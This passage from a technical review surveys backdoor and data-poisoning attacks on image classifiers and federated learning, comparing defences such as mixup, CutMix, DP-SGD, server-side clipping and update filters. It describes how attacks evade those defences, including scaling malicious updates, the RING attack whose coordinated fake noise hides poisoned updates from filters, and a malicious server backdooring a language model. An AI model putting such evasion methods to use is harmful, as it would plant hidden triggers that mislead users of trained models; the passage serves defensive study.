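Mixing was less effective against a stronger hidden-trigger attack. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) describes small changes to 500 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images that train the network to respond to a patch absent from the training images. Mixup reduced the attack's success rate from 85.3% to 69.8% and kept accuracy at 91.3%. DP-SGD reduced the success rate to 13.1% but also reduced accuracy to 70%. Augmentation can't cut up a patch that isn't there during training, though the experiment didn't include CutMix.

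*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) reports results for mislabelled images, but mixing is only one part of its defence, which first filters out suspicious training images and then trains a second network with augmentation. With a BadNets trigger on 10% of CIFAR-10, attack success was 0.27% with mixup and 0.40% with CutMix. These low rates are probably due mostly to the filter, which catches most images with such a simple trigger.

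WaNet's subtler trigger gets more images past the filter, and its success rate was 42.1% with mixup and 53.2% with CutMix. The paper lists the same two figures for a different attack, so one set may be a copying error. Mixing the image regions that most strongly activate the network, which often contain the trigger, lowered WaNet's success rate to 0.54%.

CutMix also gave little protection in a later test on vision transformers. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, used it as a baseline defence on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. CutMix lowered the success rate of a BadNets attack only from 96.3% to 87.1%, and the average over four attacks from 92.6% to 80.6%.

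## Private federated learning with malicious participants

In federated learning, participants train a shared network without handing over their images. A server sends the current network to some participants. Each trains it on its own images and sends back an update, which lists how much every parameter changed. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared network and starts the next round.

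A malicious participant can poison its own images, skip the clipping and noise, or rewrite its update before sending it. Private training therefore restrains such a participant only if the server does the clipping and adds the noise, or if the participant can't tamper with the training software. Noise added by participants weakens a backdoor, but *Your Privacy My Cloak* reported in June 2026 that it can also make poisoned updates hard to tell from honest ones, so filters that would normally remove them stop working.

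### Privacy applied by participants or by the server

When participants apply differential privacy themselves, each one runs DP-SGD on its own images. The guarantee covers individual images and holds even against a server that inspects the updates. When the server applies differential privacy instead, it clips each participant's whole update and adds noise to the sum. The guarantee then covers everything a participant contributed, but participants have to trust the server with their updates.

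Server-side clipping also limits how much a participant can inflate its update. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a malicious participant multiplied its update by 100 to outweigh the other participants' updates in the average. This planted a pixel-pattern backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, whereas poisoning the images without scaling the update left attack success at 10%, the rate expected from guessing.

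*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows what each arrangement can guarantee. If a trusted server clips the updates and adds noise, the guarantee holds whatever the malicious participants send. If participants run DP-SGD themselves, it holds only if the malicious ones also run it and do nothing beyond poisoning their data. Xie and colleagues consider this condition realistic because participants' devices often run a fixed program supplied with the app.

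Their certificates use group privacy, like the earlier ones for changed images, but can limit the number of malicious participants instead of the number of changed images. In a test with 200 participants and only the digits 0 and 1, server-applied privacy at ε of about 0.63 certified some predictions against roughly four malicious participants, who together would hold about 250 images. Accuracy on clean images was 97%. Both larger and smaller values of ε certified predictions against fewer participants, because too little noise weakens the guarantee and too much lowers the network's confidence in its predictions.

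### Noise applied and noise skipped

*Your Privacy My Cloak* studies federated learning in which the participants apply differential privacy themselves. Its first test divided MNIST evenly among 120 participants, 30 of whom trained in each round. They used DP-SGD with ε = 1 and a clipping norm of 10. Six of the 30 were malicious, and each added a white 8 × 8 square to half of its images and gave those images the target label.

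The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the malicious participants skipped the privacy step, and substantially less often when they applied it like everyone else. The researchers then added six filters from earlier work, which try to remove suspicious updates before the server averages them. Some caught the malicious updates without noise, but they gave little extra protection against those with noise.

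The table shows results from a similar test in which about half of each participant's images came from a single class. "Kept" is the share of malicious and of honest updates that the filter let through.

| Filter | Success, noise applied | Kept, malicious / honest | Success, noise skipped | Kept, malicious / honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.27% | all | 99.66% | all |
| DeepSight | 83.51% | 100% / 100% | 13.29% | 4% / 100% |
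| Flame | 65.16% | 41% / 56% | 12.81% | 2% / 66% |
| Krum | 41.85% | 41% / 56% | 99.98% | 98% / 42% |
| FreqFed | 60.68% | 42% / 56% | 99.98% | 97% / 42% |
| MESAS | 71.23% | 90% / 79% | 95.95% | 73% / 97% |
| FLShield | 90.61% | 38% / 37% | 48.14% | 37% / 37% |

The DeepSight and Flame results show most clearly that noise makes malicious updates harder to filter out. Flame removed almost every malicious update that lacked noise, which cut the malicious share of the average from 20% to below 1%. When the malicious updates carried noise, their share fell only to about 15%. The FLShield results mean little, because the network trained with it classified only about 11% of clean digits correctly.

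The attack was unusually strong because a fifth of the participants were malicious and half of their images were poisoned, so about 10% of the images in each round carried the trigger. Razmi and colleagues poisoned only about 1% of the training set when they found almost no attack success at ε = 1, so the 77% success rate here doesn't contradict their result.

### Why noise hides an update but not the backdoor

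A rough calculation shows how both can happen. For ε = 1, the noise multiplier in this test was about 45. Each participant had about 500 images, so its clipped gradients could add up to at most 500*C* in one step. In a network with 100,000 parameters, a plausible size for a small digit classifier, the noise vector would have a length of about 14,000*C*. Each update would then be almost entirely noise, and so would the differences a filter finds when it compares whole updates.

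Along any one direction, however, each participant's noise is only about 45*C*, and the noise from all 30 adds up to about 250*C*. The six malicious participants have 1,500 poisoned images between them, so they could contribute up to 1,500*C* if all their clipped gradients pointed the same way. The sum can therefore clearly push the model towards the backdoor even when no single update looks unusual.

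Measurements in *Your Privacy My Cloak* fit this explanation. Without differential privacy, the malicious updates were close together and pointed in similar directions. With noise on every update, all pairs of updates were nearly at right angles, and the distances between malicious updates overlapped those between honest ones.

The same geometry probably explains why Krum helped the attackers who skipped the noise. Krum discards the updates farthest from the others. If every honest update carries noise of length *L*, two honest updates are about 1.4*L* apart, but an update without noise is only about *L* from each of them. Krum keeps the malicious updates because they are closer to the others. Their share of the average rose from 20% to about 37%.

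### Stronger privacy can help the attacker

The clearest evidence comes from changing ε while the malicious participants apply the noise:

| ε | Success, no filter | Success, Krum | Success, Flame | Success, FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.27% | 41.85% | 65.16% | 60.68% |
| 5 | 96.56% | 77.49% | 69.25% | 12.12% |
| 10 | 96.94% | 41.26% | 13.21% | 11.42% |

Stronger privacy made the attack less successful when there was no filter, but far more successful with Flame or FreqFed, because these filters caught most malicious updates at ε = 10 and missed many at ε = 1. At ε = 5, FreqFed still removed 93% of the malicious updates, while Flame removed only 63%. Krum was an exception and did about equally well at ε = 10 and ε = 1.

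The researchers then designed an attack called RING to combine the advantages of applying and skipping the noise. The malicious participants add coordinated fake noise to their updates. It looks like privacy noise in each update but cancels out when the server sums them. At ε = 1, RING succeeded at least 98.9% of the time against every filter.

RING also relies on the noise that honest participants add to hide its malicious updates. At ε = 10, where that noise is weaker, its success rate fell to between 10% and 15% against Krum, Flame and FreqFed. Flame at ε = 10 held the success rates of all three versions of the attack to between 11% and 14%, with a clean accuracy of about 90%. This combination was a working defence on MNIST, but it gives fairly weak privacy.

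The coordination also has limits. With only two malicious participants in a round, their fake noise has to be exactly opposite, and MESAS removed 95% of their updates. In another test at ε = 1, where the server picked participants at random and used no filter, RING succeeded 91.0% of the time when 10% of all participants were malicious, but 37.5% of the time when 5% were. When the attackers split the trigger into pieces and each trained on one piece, RING succeeded only 33.1% of the time, even without a filter.

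### Results beyond MNIST

*Your Privacy My Cloak* also covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of tweets labelled as positive or negative. Across the four datasets and six filters, RING succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for attackers who applied the noise normally and 51.9% for those who skipped it. These averages are for ε = 5 on MNIST and the tweets, and ε = 20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

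The results on the other datasets are less convincing than those on MNIST. In a CIFAR-10 test without filters, RING succeeded about 94% of the time, but the network's clean accuracy was only about 27%, which is too low for practical use. The privacy guarantee at ε = 20 is also weak.

The tweet classifiers' accuracy was mostly between 53% and 67%, where guessing gives about 50%. Noise didn't hide the malicious updates from Flame on this task. Even at ε = 1, Flame kept only 1% of them, whether or not they carried noise. The researchers point out that noise can't hide differences that come from the participants' data if those differences are large enough. Masking is therefore a risk, but it doesn't happen with every filter and dataset.

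### Earlier tests with noise from the server

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) directly compared local and central differential privacy. One test used EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits, with a single white pixel as the trigger. In the CIFAR-10 test, the attacker taught the network to label red cars as cats, without adding a trigger to the images. One malicious participant took part in every round, alongside 23 honest ones on EMNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10.

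| Dataset | Who adds noise | ε | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | Nobody | none | 88% | 92% |
| EMNIST | All participants | 3 | 10% | 62% |
| EMNIST | All participants | 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| EMNIST | Server | 3 | 6% | 78% |
| EMNIST | Server | 8 | 38% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nobody | none | 90% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | All participants | 2.5 | 10% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | All participants | 7 | 43% | 79% |
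| CIFAR-10 | Server | 2.8 | 8% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Server | 6 | 48% | 82% |

At the stronger privacy settings, noise added by the server reduced accuracy much less than noise added by participants, and it stopped the backdoor slightly better. The server's ε measures privacy for a participant's whole dataset, while the participants' ε measures it for a single record, so similar values don't mean equal privacy.

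The results for noise added by participants assume that the attacker adds it too. In further tests where only the honest participants added noise, the backdoor was stronger than without any privacy protection. A suggested reason is that private training limits what honest participants can contribute, so a participant who ignores it has more influence.

Clipping by the server can have little effect on accuracy when malicious updates are unusually large. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, from 2019, about 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds. Clipping every update to a norm of at most 3 largely stopped the attack and hardly affected accuracy. But that backdoor made the network read certain people's 7s as 1s, and honest participants could have had correctly labelled 7s in the same handwriting, which would have counteracted the attack. Honest participants' data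 wouldn't counteract a trigger patch in this way.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reached a less favourable conclusion with a network that predicts the next word in a sentence. The attacker knew the server's clipping limit and kept its updates within that limit. The backdoor still worked for some sentences when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. Tighter clipping and more noise stopped the backdoor but also greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary text.

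In the 2026 experiments, adding server noise on top of the participants' own noise cut RING's success on MNIST from 99.91% to 42.45%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 88.24% to 11.18%, about the level of guessing. Honest updates carried both kinds of noise, while RING's fake noise had already cancelled out. This result doesn't show how well RING would work if only the server added noise, since its attackers would then have no honest noise to imitate.

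### Other recent evidence

Filters can also fail without privacy noise. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who controlled only one participant, which the server was expected to select about five times in 50 rounds. The attacker optimised its trigger on simulated versions of other participants' training. Against 12 defences on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the attack succeeded 70% to 100% of the time in most scenarios.

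Many federated systems can't use these filters because they use secure aggregation. Participants encrypt their updates so that the server learns only the sum and can't inspect individual updates.

Theoretical work supports the idea that privacy and filtering interfere with each other, though it doesn't deal with backdoors specifically. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes an unavoidable error that arises when participants add privacy noise and the server also guards against malicious updates. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that adding privacy noise to a robust averaging rule doesn't guarantee that training will settle near a good solution. The output of such a rule can change a lot when one participant's data changes, so hiding that change takes more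 noise.

Participants can't rely on the server to apply differential privacy if the server is the attacker. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a malicious server planted a backdoor in a language model. The participants applied clipping and noise themselves, but this made the model less useful without removing the backdoor. The noise multiplier was only 0.0001, far too small for meaningful privacy, but larger values severely disrupted training.
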